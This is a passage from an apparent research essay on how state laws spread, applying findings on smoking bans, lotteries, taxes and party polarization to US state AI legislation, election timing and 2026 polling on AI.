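They tested all four mechanisms on the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000, using three kinds of smoking restriction. For learning, they measured the share of a state's population already living under a local restriction. For imitation, they checked whether the nearest bigger city had adopted the restriction, which for Oakland meant San Francisco. For competition, they added up the population of cities within ten miles that had no restriction and divided it by the city's own population. If neither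 had a restriction, a town next to a city five times its size scored 5.0 and the city scored 0.2. For coercion, they recorded whether the state had passed its own law or barred local ones.

The study found evidence for all four effects. Imitation faded quickly, as one would expect if following a leader is only worthwhile soon after the leader acts, and the other effects lasted longer. Larger cities learned more, worried less about losing business to their neighbors and imitated less. Small governments copied without learning, which is worrying for state legislatures with few staff.

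However, the measure of learning shows only that a city had the opportunity to learn. Officials in a city surrounded by smoking bans could have studied them carefully or merely followed a fashion. Shipan and Volden defend the measure by pointing out that governments rarely repealed smoking restrictions and that public health research found they worked. Most AI laws have no comparable record, so a state passing one after many others have is much weaker evidence that its legislators learned anything.

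Coercion can also speed up the passage of laws it is meant to stop. North Carolina's legislature once barred new local smoking rules but gave localities three months to pass their own first. They passed 89, compared with 16 in all the years before. State legislators might likewise hurry to pass AI laws if they expect Congress to preempt new ones but spare those already on the books.

Electoral pressure can affect how governments learn from one another. Gilardi (2016) points out that governments learn about a policy's political success as well as its effects, and are more likely to adopt policies compatible with re-election. A legislator who watches a governor in another state sign a popular chatbot law learns that the law is popular before anyone knows its effects.

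### How researchers estimate the effect of an election

The standard method in this field is event history analysis, which Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry brought to the study of state policy. Their paper *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (1990) used it to explain which states created lotteries and when.

Each observation is one state in one year. A state enters the data in the year the first state adopts the policy and drops out after adopting it, since it can no longer do so. The states still in the data in a given year are the "risk set". New Hampshire created the first modern lottery in 1964, so it contributes one state-year, while a state that never created one contributes every year through 1986, when the data end. Berry and Berry had about 900 state-years, only 3% of which were adoptions.

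The method estimates the probability that a state adopts the policy this year if it has not already done so. It adds up the effects of the state's circumstances to get a score, then turns the score into a probability. Berry and Berry used a probit model, in which the probability is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the score. A score of 0 means a 50% chance, and a score of −2 means about 2%.

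In Berry and Berry's estimates, a state's score for adopting a lottery starts at −4.62. Average income adds 2.06, revenue 20% below spending adds 0.36, and two neighbors with lotteries add 0.50. An average share of religious fundamentalists, who tended to oppose gambling, subtracts 0.62, which brings the total to −2.32. The score rises by 0.79 in a year with an election for governor, and by 0.56 in a year that is neither an election year nor the year after one.

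| Year in the governor's four-year cycle | Score | Chance of creating a lottery that year |
|---|---|---|
| Election year | −1.53 | 6.3% |
| Year after the election | −2.32 | 1.0% |
| Each of the other two years | −1.76 | 3.9% |

This state has about a 14% chance of creating a lottery over the four years. The election year accounts for roughly two-fifths of that chance, compared with a quarter if elections made no difference.

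Event history analysis can also separate copying from coincidence, at least partly. Because the equation includes income, religion and the budget, the analysis attributes to a neighbor's lottery only what those factors do not explain. It cannot account for unmeasured influences, such as a lobbyist who works in both states.

### Lotteries before elections, taxes after them

Lotteries suited this test because voters liked them. They raise money without forcing anyone to pay, and Berry and Berry expected politicians to create them shortly before elections, when voters could reward them for it. The estimates are consistent with this, though they rest on fewer than thirty adoptions and the effect is only moderately significant. *The Geography, Economics, and Politics of Lottery Adoption* (2006), a review published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, also lists election timing among the factors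 that explain which states adopted lotteries.

New taxes show the opposite pattern. Berry and Berry applied the same method to taxes that states adopted during the twentieth century, and reported in 1992 that adoption was more likely when the next election was far away, the state was in a fiscal crisis and neighboring states already had the tax. Both results arise because politicians schedule popular measures just before an election and unpopular ones just after, when voters have the most time to forget them before the next election.

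The contrast helps to rule out the explanation that legislatures simply pass more laws in election years, since taxes would then cluster in those years too. Lotteries also did little to solve the budget problems that prompted them. No state's lottery raised as much as 5% of the general revenue that the state collected for itself. Lotteries are not symbolic, since they bring in money, but they let politicians respond to a budget crisis before an election without doing anything painful.

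Berry and Berry also argued that elections make copying stronger. For a state with average finances, going from no neighbors with lotteries to four raises the yearly chance of adoption from 0.1% to 2.2% in the year after an election, and from 1.3% to 11% in an election year. But their equation has no term for the combination of elections and neighbors. The jump in election years is larger in percentage points because of the shape of the bell curve, on which the same increase in the score adds more to the chance when the score is already closer to the middle. Proportionally, neighbors matter less in election years, raising the chance about eightfold instead of more than fifteenfold. So the study gives decent evidence that elections bring forward popular laws, but little evidence that they make legislators more inclined to follow neighboring states.

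For AI, the lottery result predicts that states will pass popular measures such as deepfake laws mostly before elections. The tax result predicts that they will wait until after elections to impose duties with visible costs for local employers or consumers. A strong frontier safety law does not fit either case neatly. Its costs fall on a few companies, so most voters have no reason to resent it, but those companies can punish its sponsor in any year.

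### When legislators skip the learning

Many state laws spread slowly at first, while a few states try them out, and then faster as the results come in, as we would expect if legislators learned before they acted. Others spread almost at once, before anyone could know whether they worked.

Sean Nicholson-Crotty, a political scientist, argued in 2009 that legislators sometimes pass a law without waiting for evidence because they would lose the votes an early law could bring. He argued that how often they do this depends on the issue's salience, meaning how much voters notice it and weigh it when they vote, and its complexity, meaning how much specialist knowledge it takes to understand the policy.

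Legislators gain more from acting quickly when an issue is salient. But a complex bill is riskier to rush, because legislators who do not understand it may be blamed for effects nobody foresaw, and it is also harder to explain to voters. On this reasoning, salient and simple laws should spread fastest. When a law is both salient and complex, legislators have reasons to hurry and reasons to wait.

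Menon and Mallinson (2022), in *Policy Diffusion Speed*, tested the claim again with the State Policy Innovation and Diffusion database, which covers more than 700 state policies. They found that public attention does less to speed up a law as its subject gets more complex, and may even slow it down.

The size of this effect varied considerably among the collections in the database, which is not surprising given their contents. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, describe the main ones: 187 policies from the Uniform Law Commission, which concentrates on nonpartisan legislation; 104 policies mostly about professional licensing; 52 agreements between states; and 79 policies from an earlier academic collection. Few voters have heard of a model law on transferring property to children, for example, so its spread is weak evidence about salience.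 When Menon and Mallinson reweighted the sample to resemble a plausible mix of all state laws, the main result held.

Their finding implies that legislators may rush to pass AI laws because AI is in the news, but not because it is hard to understand. Complexity might still produce bad laws by leaving legislators dependent on whoever offers them a draft.

### Borrowed text

Many organizations offer state legislators draft bills. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) traces national campaigns for state laws to the women's suffrage movement and the push for mothers' pensions in the early twentieth century. More ideological organizations have since joined in, including the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) and, on the left, the State Innovation Exchange. Both distribute model bills, which legislators can introduce with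 few or no changes.

Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found that legislators relied more on ALEC's model bills where they had less time and fewer staff, and Joshua Jansa, Eric Hansen and Virginia Gray found that less professional legislatures copied more of the wording of other states' laws. Shipan and Volden similarly found that smaller cities imitated more and learned less.

Legislatures can have good reasons to copy, though. The Uniform Law Commission exists so that states can pass the same text, which benefits businesses that operate in several states. A part-time legislature that copies a well-tested law word for word may do better than one that writes its own. Copying an untested law is riskier, because any mistake spreads with the text and no state tries an alternative. Identical wording is evidence of a common source, but not of whether legislators learned anything. Nor does it mean that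 one state copied another, since both may have taken the text from the same organization.

Model bills also complicate the electoral explanation, because legislators who introduce them may be trying to show voters where they stand, returning a favor to the group that drafted the bill, or both.

### Party has become the strongest predictor

The lottery study found that states where one party held the governorship and both chambers were less likely to create a lottery, contrary to Berry and Berry's expectation. Party control has since become far more important. DellaVigna and Kim studied 602 state laws from the 1950s to the 2010s, including 53 policies that economists considered important enough to evaluate.

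For each state that had not yet passed a law, DellaVigna and Kim measured whether the states that had passed it included more of the states most similar to it than chance would predict. They scored this on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose 16 states have a law. If five of them are among the 15 states most similar to a given state, about as many as chance would predict, the score is about 0. If ten are, the score is nearly 1. They calculated these scores for geography, for demographic and economic similarity, for how the states vote in presidential elections, and for which party controls the government, so the effects are comparable.

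From the 1950s to the 1990s, adoption by nearby states best predicted whether a state would pass a law. The effect of geography, measured as a change in the log odds of passage, was 0.36 in the 1970s and 0.42 in the 2010s. The effect of adoption by states that vote similarly rose from 0.07 in the 1980s to 0.48 in the 2010s. For states that one party fully controls, adoption by other states under the same party now has the largest effect, at 0.64. If a state has a 5% chance of passing a law in a given year, that chance rises to about 7% when the score for geography goes from 0 to 1, and to about 9% when the score for party control does.

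DellaVigna and Kim checked whether states run by the same party adopt similar laws simply because their voters are similar. When they added measures of public opinion and of migration between states, the effect of party control hardly changed. They also followed states that went from divided government to control by one party. In the last two decades, but not before, these states became more likely to pass laws aligned with the party in charge, and no more likely to pass bipartisan ones. Mallinson and other political scientists have also found growing polarization in the laws states adopt.

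Party can outweigh federal money and residents' need when states decide whether to adopt a policy, as Medicaid shows. Under the 2010 health reform, the federal government offered to pay all the costs of newly eligible people through 2016 and at least 90% afterwards if states expanded coverage. Republican-voting states had a larger share of residents who stood to gain, but they accepted later or not at all. When Medicaid began in the 1960s, a state's politics did not predict how quickly it joined.

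Laws also spread faster than they used to, but almost all of the increase is in laws that reach 11 to 20 states within ten years. The share that reach more than 20 has not changed. DellaVigna and Kim also sorted the policies in their economics sample by whether research had found them effective, and party politics had become more important for both groups. This suggests that good evidence does not protect a policy from partisanship, which is a bad sign for learning.

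*Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* reports a more encouraging experiment, in which municipal officials saw accounts of other cities' zoning and foreclosure policies and could choose to read more. Officials ideologically inclined against a policy were relatively unwilling to learn about it, but they became more willing when the account stressed that the policy had worked or that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere. However, an official risks much less by reading about a policy than by voting for it.

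### What to expect of AI laws

The research supports different predictions for different kinds of AI law. Deepfake laws are salient and simple. Anyone can understand why the state should punish someone for faking a sexual image of a classmate, and neither party defends the practice. These laws should therefore spread fast in both Republican and Democratic states and share much of their wording, with legislatures rarely waiting to see how earlier laws work. They made up nearly half of the 2025 laws MultiState counted, which at least fits the prediction.

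Frontier safety laws are among the most complex that states have attempted, and few voters follow them, so they should spread slowly and mostly among states that one party controls. DellaVigna and Kim simulated how a law introduced in California would spread under the patterns of the 1990s and the 2010s. Under the 1990s pattern, it spreads through the West and to similar states elsewhere. Under the 2010s pattern, it spreads to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, while Utah and Arizona become less likely to adopt it. New York enacted the only other frontier safety law of 2025, which fits the later pattern, but one state is very little evidence. States that pass such laws later will probably borrow the California or New York text.

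States have little chance to learn from one another's frontier safety laws. Shipan and Volden (2021), in *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)*, argue that good policies spread more easily when states can observe one another's experiments, have time to learn from them, and have policymakers with the right incentives and expertise. A frontier safety law gives other states little to observe as long as no catastrophe happens. California and New York also passed their laws too close together in 2025 for either to see the other's results. Chatbot laws require warnings that are easy to check, so other states could learn from them within months.

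These predictions are tentative for two reasons. First, the usual studies cover laws that spread. DellaVigna and Kim's main analysis excluded any policy that ended with fewer than five adopters, so it would have excluded frontier safety laws as they stood at the end of 2025. Second, Mallinson and Jansa examined 83 policies that at least 42 states eventually adopted and showed that key results change depending on when in a policy's spread researchers study it. AI laws are near the start of their spread, when estimates are most likely to change.

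Economic competition may also work differently for AI laws. A smoking ban could send diners to the next town, but a chatbot law usually protects the state's users no matter where the company has its offices, so a company gains little by moving. California is the exception because it has offices and jobs to lose.

The most serious weakness is that nearly all of these studies record only whether and when a state adopted a policy. DellaVigna and Kim's data contain no legal text, no repeals, and no measure of how strict a law is. A frontier safety law with outside inspections and large fines would count the same as one that asks developers to publish a document of their own choosing. The research can therefore help predict when and where AI laws will appear, but not how strong they will be, since a law copied quickly in an election year could still be strong if the original was well written.

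## Do elections explain when and where AI bills appear?

Berry and Berry included the election calendar in their equations for lotteries and taxes. The main studies of state AI bills measure party control, income, unemployment and shared wording, but none measures whether legislators were facing an election soon, even though some explain their results by what legislators think voters want. The best evidence on timing is therefore a rough comparison of 2025, when two states held regular legislative elections, with 2026, when 46 did.

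### The laws passed before ChatGPT

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, studied 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law. They used event history analysis, as the lottery study did, to estimate how likely each state was to pass its first AI law in a given year. A second version allowed for several laws per state. The equations included fifteen factors, among them income, unemployment, the governor's party, the professionalism of the legislature and whether a neighboring state already had an AI law.

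States were less likely to pass an AI law when unemployment or inflation was high. There was weaker evidence that large economies and full Democratic control made a law more likely. AI laws in neighboring or ideologically similar states made no detectable difference, so the study found no sign of the copying that DellaVigna and Kim found among older laws.

Parinandi and colleagues suggest an explanation for the unemployment result: legislators thought voters saw AI as a threat to jobs, so they did not want to seem to be encouraging it. The equations cannot test this because they do not include election years, margins of victory or who was running again. If the explanation is right, voters gave legislators a reason to avoid AI laws when unemployment was high. That is plausible, since many of the early bills promoted the industry. Utah's 2020 law, for example, set up a partnership between universities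 and companies.

The inflation result is weaker than it looks. The study used the national rate, which is the same for every state, so the estimate rests on about half a dozen yearly values. Inflation peaked in 2022, when most legislatures also held elections, and the equations cannot separate the two effects. The study also included fifteen factors with at most 27 adoptions, far fewer than the common rule of thumb of about ten events per factor.

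The team also examined more than 1,700 votes from 32 roll calls on AI bills, focusing on final passage. On bills that protected consumers, the chance of a yes vote was about 99.8% for a Democrat and 84% for a Republican. On other AI bills, mostly about economic development, the parties did not clearly differ. When nearly everyone votes yes, roll calls provide little evidence of which legislators sincerely supported a bill and which were posing.

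Members of the committee that handled a consumer protection bill were more likely to vote for it. This finding is about individual legislators. Migineishvili and colleagues attribute a much broader claim to Parinandi's team, that states with AI committees pass more consumer protection laws.

Parinandi himself calls the study dated. In the interview *Making AI policy* (Grossmann 2025), he said that legislators had found it hard to learn what the public wanted on AI. This is a problem for the electoral explanation of these early laws, because legislators can hardly take a popular position without knowing which position is popular.

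### Weak laws from bargaining

Legislators were worried about AI before most voters had used a chatbot. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release. Of the 129 offices in 44 states that answered, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73% called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

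With a response rate of about 2%, the survey could easily be biased, because legislators who answer a survey about AI probably care more about it than their colleagues do. Republicans were also over-represented, at 65% of the sample against 54% of all legislators. The survey covered knowledge of AI, policy preferences and whom legislators listen to, but not re-election. Still, it is some evidence that legislators were sincerely concerned about AI at a time when the issue could win few votes.

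The parties disagreed about how strong the rules should be. While 67% of Democrats favored formal government regulation, only 38% of Republicans did, and most Republicans preferred something softer. Jacobson and colleagues then followed four sets of bills through the legislatures of Idaho, Illinois and Colorado to see how this disagreement affected them.

In 2019, an Idaho Republican sponsored a bill to regulate software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. The bill first required the software to be free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, so he dropped that requirement but kept one that made the software's documents public. The legislature passed the revised bill unanimously. The same year, both parties in Illinois supported a law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Some Republicans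 voted against a 2021 amendment to the law that required some employers to report the race of applicants and hires, even though the amendment had no enforcement provisions.

Jacobson and colleagues call soft rules like these a lowest common denominator. In their account, weak laws can arise without an election because sponsors remove whatever the other party objects to until the bill can pass. One Illinois Democrat worried that notifying applicants would do nothing about discrimination while giving employers cover to use the software. This concern resembles Edelman's complaint about reassurance, though here the cause was a compromise.

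The case studies cannot show how common message bills are, because Jacobson and colleagues chose to study enacted laws, partly to avoid proposals that were only symbolic. A law weakened by bargaining can also have the same text as one weakened to please donors or voters. The amendments and testimony are the best places to look for the difference.

### Shared text and "symbolic duplication"

If legislators mostly wanted headlines, many might save effort by introducing ready-made bills. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a collaboration between Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) searched 1,804 AI bills for borrowed text. The bills, 1,564 from the states and 240 from Congress, were introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025.

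Researchers compared the bills, sentence by sentence, with three model bills. The software company Workday had reportedly promoted one, a civil rights group had written another, and ALEC had published the third. A bill counted as highly similar if at least ten of the model's longer sentences closely matched its text. Only a handful of bills a year met that standard for any of the models, and only four in the whole period matched ALEC's. The number of bills similar to the Workday model peaked in 2024 and then fell, possibly because of press coverage and opposition from campaigners.

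These three models account for very little of the legislation. Legislators may still have copied from one another or from other groups, which the comparison would miss. The study has no information on sponsors' elections.

It does, however, show how the subjects of bills changed from year to year. AI-generated content, including deepfakes, rose from 18% of the subjects Pham and colleagues assigned to bills in 2023 to 33% in 2024, then fell to 22% in early 2025. The lottery research would predict an election-year peak in a popular subject. But many of these bills targeted deepfakes in political campaigns, and even a legislator with no interest in re-election would want such a law in place before people voted. A better test would separate bills on sexual deepfakes from bills on political ones, since only the latter have a natural deadline in November.

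Kim's 2025 Georgia Tech dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, comes closest to identifying symbolic lawmaking. Kim compared the text of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025 and found that legislators reintroduced old bills in their own state, filed near-identical bills within one session, and used similar language across states, but seldom reused text from another state's earlier session. Kim calls the duplication within a session "symbolic" and concludes that similar wording often reflects routine and signaling rather than the spread of policy between states.

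Duplicate bills are probably not all symbolic. Some are companion bills like New York's, which save time by starting in both chambers at once. A duplicate looks more like political messaging if several members of one chamber file the same text so that each can have a bill. Text similarity alone cannot distinguish these cases from ordinary procedure.

Kim also estimated that bills were more likely to pass when the sponsor belonged to the same party as the governor and the legislative majority, when more members co-sponsored them, and when the state had more technology workers and greater institutional capacity. None of these factors measures the election calendar or the safety of the sponsor's seat.

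### Which states introduce bills, and which bills fail

Two studies from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, address where bills appear. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) uses qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions shared by states with the same outcome. With only 50 states, this method can be more informative than estimating a separate effect for each condition, but it does not show that the conditions caused the outcome.

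Of the 385 bills examined, many came from states with younger populations and Democratic-leaning voters, and from high-income states with Democratic governors. New York, California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington fit both descriptions. Few bills came from Republican-leaning states, or from states that had older populations and were either poor or led by Republican governors.

The companion study, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues 2026), found that 44 of 114 bills on responsible governance (38.6%) had passed by 20 October 2025, compared with 15.5% of bills on transparency and trust and a still lower share of bills protecting individuals. The study suggests that governance bills pass easily because they build institutions and few people oppose them. Protecting individuals involves harder choices, such as how to balance the interests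 of insurers and patients.

Rich and well-educated states had more failed bills and higher failure rates. This and Parinandi's finding that large economies were more likely to have AI laws can both be true, because a state that introduces many bills can pass more laws even if a larger share of its bills fail. For example, a rich state that introduces 100 bills and passes 8% has eight laws, while a poor state that introduces 10 and passes 30% has three.

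Denford and colleagues do suggest that where a Democratic governor faces a Republican-leaning electorate, a Republican legislature may stall the governor's AI bills to deny the governor a victory, leaving the bills "more symbolic than actionable". That motive is electoral, but the explanation is speculative and concerns the weakest of their four patterns. Their data include the governor's party and the state's voting habits, but not how close elections were, when they took place, or which party controlled each chamber.

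The Brookings data may also be incomplete. Its 385 bills are about a third of the number MultiState recorded for 2025 alone. Earlier in the series, the Brookings researchers reported that no bill on sexual deepfakes or child abuse images had yet become law, although MultiState counted 67 deepfake laws of all kinds in 2025.

### Did the 2026 elections bring more laws?

Popular laws should cluster before elections if AI follows the pattern of lotteries. Brennen's mid-year count for NYU points the other way.

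| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislatures holding regular sessions | 50 | 46 |
| AI laws by 1 July | 121 | 109 |
| States with at least one AI law by 1 July | 39 | 29 |
| Data center laws by 1 July | 27 | 28 |
| States passing laws on companion chatbots or similar products | 2 in the full year | 14 by 1 July |

The election probably did not cause the fall from 121 laws to 109. Four legislatures met in 2025 but not in 2026. States with an AI law by July 2025 had about three on average, so four such states would have passed about twelve, which equals the drop. Counts of this size would also often differ by a dozen by chance.

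The fall from 39 states with an AI law to 29 is only partly explained by the four legislatures that did not meet in 2026. Among legislatures that met, the share with an AI law by 1 July fell from 78% to 63%. But ten of the 21 states without a law were still in session. If the four states that did not meet are among the other eleven, only seven legislatures had finished their 2026 sessions without passing an AI law.

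In the second half of 2025, states passed 38 more AI laws, and seven more states joined the list. In 2026, California's legislature again approved a large group of AI bills at the end of its session (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). By mid-September, Newsom had signed several, on chatbots and independent audits, but had not decided on the rest. States would need to pass 50 laws in the second half of 2026 to match the 2025 total of 159.

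The number of AI bills rose, though by how much is uncertain. Curi (2026), in *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus*, cites an NCSL count of more than 600 bills in 47 states, up 24% from the year before. That count cannot include every AI bill, because NCSL's tracker already listed more than 800 by 20 March, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). The 24% probably describes a subset of bills, but that subset is hard to match to other counts. It implies a 2025 base of roughly 480 to 560 bills, while IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) gives NCSL's 2025 count of bills on the private sector as 589.

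*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from Engine, a group that represents startups, reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states. That is also about 24% above MultiState's 1,208 for 2025, but the match could be a coincidence if the counts used different rules. Bills held over from 2025 could also inflate any of these totals.

Different trackers' counts of AI laws for the same year vary by more than the counts differ between years. For 2025, *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) reports roughly 100 laws in 38 states, while Brennen reports 159 in 46. MultiState also raised its own 2025 total from 136 laws, the figure quoted by the Institute for Family Studies (2026), to 144.

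Position-taking would produce the pattern of more bills and slightly fewer laws, since a member can introduce a bill for the sake of a press release and let it die. Shorter even-year sessions would also produce it, because they leave less time to pass bills. The federal order of December 2025 would have the same effect, because it threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband money over burdensome AI laws, while legislators could still introduce bills at no risk to the state.

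Brennen found little evidence that the order had deterred particular states. By July, 61% of states under full Republican control had passed an AI law, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control. States without new laws had more broadband money at stake on average, but counting California among the states with new laws would reverse that difference.

The kinds of laws changed more than the number. Chatbot laws went from two Democratic states in 2025 to fourteen states in 2026, eight under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. This is the best support in the 2026 record for the electoral explanation, because a salient and easily understood measure spread through both parties in an election year. But the order had also marked child safety as an area that Washington should leave to the states, and California and New York had just passed laws that other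 states could build on. The election, the order or the earlier laws could each have caused the surge.

### Other explanations

Elections cannot explain why the total number of AI bills grew so much. Most states held legislative elections in 2018, 2020 and 2022, yet state legislators introduced only 181 AI bills in that whole period. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the yearly number of bills rose more than sixfold between 2023 and 2025, and it kept growing through a year when most states held no elections. Bills on AI and health also increased each year. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *State Legislative Trends in Artificial Intelligence and Health (2023-2025)* (2026) counts 247 of them, with 15 in 2023 and 168 in 2025, which leaves 64 for 2024.

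New products and the harms people saw from them better explain this timing. They explain less about location, since people in different states can use the same chatbots. Visible harms and elections may also work together, because a scandal makes voters care and gives legislators who want their votes a reason to act quickly. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether legislators who were not facing voters reacted to the same scandal.

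Congress's inaction on AI helps to explain why states act at all. In September 2026, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance in Congress before the midterms was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. Federal inaction also makes it easier for state politicians to claim credit. When Newsom issued an AI executive order that month, his office described Trump and Congress as "asleep at the wheel". But federal inaction is the same in every state, so it cannot explain why New York introduces far more bills than Wyoming.

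Interest groups vary more from place to place. Parinandi told Grossmann that he thought consumer groups had driven the consumer protection laws and large technology companies had driven the laws meant to attract investment. Companies have also supported some safety rules. Curi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the two California bills on independent verification that Newsom signed in September 2026. The industry is divided, however, and *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones 2026) describes a technology trade association's complaint that inconsistent state laws raise costs. None of the quantitative studies measures lobbying, so judgments about these groups' importance rest largely on informed opinion.

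Party and wealth are the best-supported explanations of where bills appear. In Pham and colleagues' data, New York, Massachusetts and California, all wealthy and Democratic-leaning, introduced about a quarter of all state AI bills. The evidence on legislative capacity is mixed. Kim found that it helped bills pass, while Parinandi and colleagues found no effect of professionalism on adoption. Capacity might matter more for the quality of laws, since legislators without expert staff could write weak ones in any year, whatever their motives. Shields and Eje (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policies and Scientific Expertise in U.S. State Legislatures*, summarize a Rutgers University project that found very few state legislators with a background in AI.

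Many AI bills also offer little to a candidate. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*, a preliminary tally, lists 223 bills on the public sector's own use of AI, more than in any other category. Few voters will reward a rule about how an agency buys software. Elections could still affect which subjects legislators choose and how strong the bills are, but the total number of bills is a poor measure of that influence.

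### A test that would separate them

One test is to compare the four states that vote in odd years with the other 46. If elections matter, popular AI bills should have peaked in Virginia and New Jersey in 2025 and in the 46 even-year states in 2026. National influences, such as a new model or a federal order, would affect both groups and largely cancel out. All four odd-year states vote in 2027, so that year's sessions offer another test.

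Four states are so few that only a very large effect would stand out. At the 2025 average of about three laws per state, they would pass around 13 AI laws a year, and chance alone could raise or lower that by seven. Virginia also got a new governor in January 2026, which could change what becomes law there for reasons unrelated to the election calendar.

Comparing members of the same chamber would work better. California's 40 state senators serve four-year terms, and half the seats are up for election every two years. Even-numbered districts voted in 2026 and odd-numbered ones vote in 2028. A district's number has nothing to do with AI, so the two halves should differ little except in how soon they face voters. They serve in the same session, under the same governor, and deal with the same lobbyists. The order reverses two years later, so a researcher can also compare how the same senator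 acts when an election is near and when it is further off.

Senators may introduce more bills on every subject when they are about to face voters, so a study should measure the share of each senator's bills that concern AI, or a popular AI topic such as chatbots for children. Pooling several states with staggered senate terms would provide enough bills to detect a moderate effect.

Term limits offer a different comparison, because in the sixteen states that have them, some sponsors cannot run for their seat again. If electoral incentives drive AI bills, these members should introduce fewer AI bills, or stronger ones. But many of them seek another office. Scott Wiener, the California senator who sponsored SB 53, won his last permitted term in 2024 and then ran for Congress in 2026, so he still faced electoral pressure. Researchers would have to separate term-limited members who were retiring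 from those who were running for another office.

| Comparison | Sign that elections matter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Odd-year states with the other 46 | Popular AI bills peak in each group's own election years | Only four odd-year states |
| Senators facing voters with colleagues in the same chamber | A larger share of AI bills, or weaker ones, from those facing voters | Colleagues also want their party to keep its majority, which shrinks the difference |
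| Retiring members with those seeking re-election or higher office | Fewer AI bills, or stronger ones, from retiring members | Members may hide or change their plans |

A count of bills would not show whether they are symbolic. Coders who did not know the sponsor or the date could score each bill on its coverage, duties, verification, penalties and enforcement, and record whether the sponsor asked for a hearing. If senators up for election introduced more AI bills than other senators, but those bills were weaker and rarely got a hearing, position-taking would be the natural explanation. If their bills were as strong as other senators' bills and passed as often, elections would be producing substantive laws.

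The same data could help test the rival explanations. Dates of local incidents would show whether bills follow harms, and lobbying records and model bills would show where organized groups were active. Comparing members of one chamber would control for state wealth and legislative capacity, which are the same for all of them. MultiState and NCSL already have most of the bill records, and election calendars are public. Scoring the texts would take the most time.

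## Did AI safety bills win votes, money or office in 2026?

Voters can reward the sponsor of an AI safety law only if they want such laws and think about them when they vote. In 2026 a large majority of Americans wanted the government to keep AI under control, but very few chose a candidate for that reason.

### What people wanted and what they voted on

AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting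 workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Democrats and Republicans shared the worry about AI, and few people thought either party was better at handling it.

These questions are easy to agree with because they state an aim without mentioning a law, a cost, or state or local government. Someone who answers "extremely important" might therefore be equally happy with a state law that sends inspectors into AI companies and one that calls for the companies to publish a document.

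Polls that asked voters to pick a single issue gave very different results. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published by Transformer, a news site on AI policy, reports two of them. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports a third, and *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports a fourth, by the Republican polling firm Cygnal. Exit polls then seemed to contradict all four, judging by the figures in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

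| Poll | What voters had to do | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Name any issue as the most important in deciding their vote | Under 0.5% named AI or data centers; 22% named the economy | Hashim and colleagues |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Pick "the most important problem facing the US today" | 3% picked AI | Hashim and colleagues |
| NBC News, October | Give the most important issue facing the country | 3% gave AI data centers | Reason |
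| Cygnal, after the election | Say what drove their vote | 1% said AI, the lowest of all the options | Mills |
| NBC News exit poll | Rate AI and data centers as a factor in their vote | 56% said crucial or major | Gage |
| CBS News exit poll | Rate data centers as a factor in their vote | Over half said major | CBS News |

Both sets of results can be right, because a voter can call ten issues "major" but rank only one first. Many people also disliked data centers because they feared higher electricity bills, so a voter could rate data centers as a major factor and still name the cost of living as the top issue.

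The CBS exit polls come closest to testing whether this dislike changed votes. Most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still predominantly voted Republican. CBS News (2026) attributed the result largely to the economy and inflation. Every question in the table is about AI in general or data centers. Anyone who chose a candidate because of incident reports or safety audits would be a small part of an already small group.

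### Why this favors the headline

Broad support and low salience push a sponsor toward the weak version of a bill. In the model of the sponsor's choice, broad support raises *H*, the value of the headline, because almost anyone who hears that the state has acted on AI will approve. Low salience lowers *q*, the chance that voters notice what the bill contains.

If only the 3% of voters who rank AI first learn what the bill contains, the sponsor of the strong bill gains an extra 0.24 points (8 × 0.03) and loses an extra 4. Each of those voters would have to count for about 17 times as much as the model assumes to make the strong bill worthwhile.

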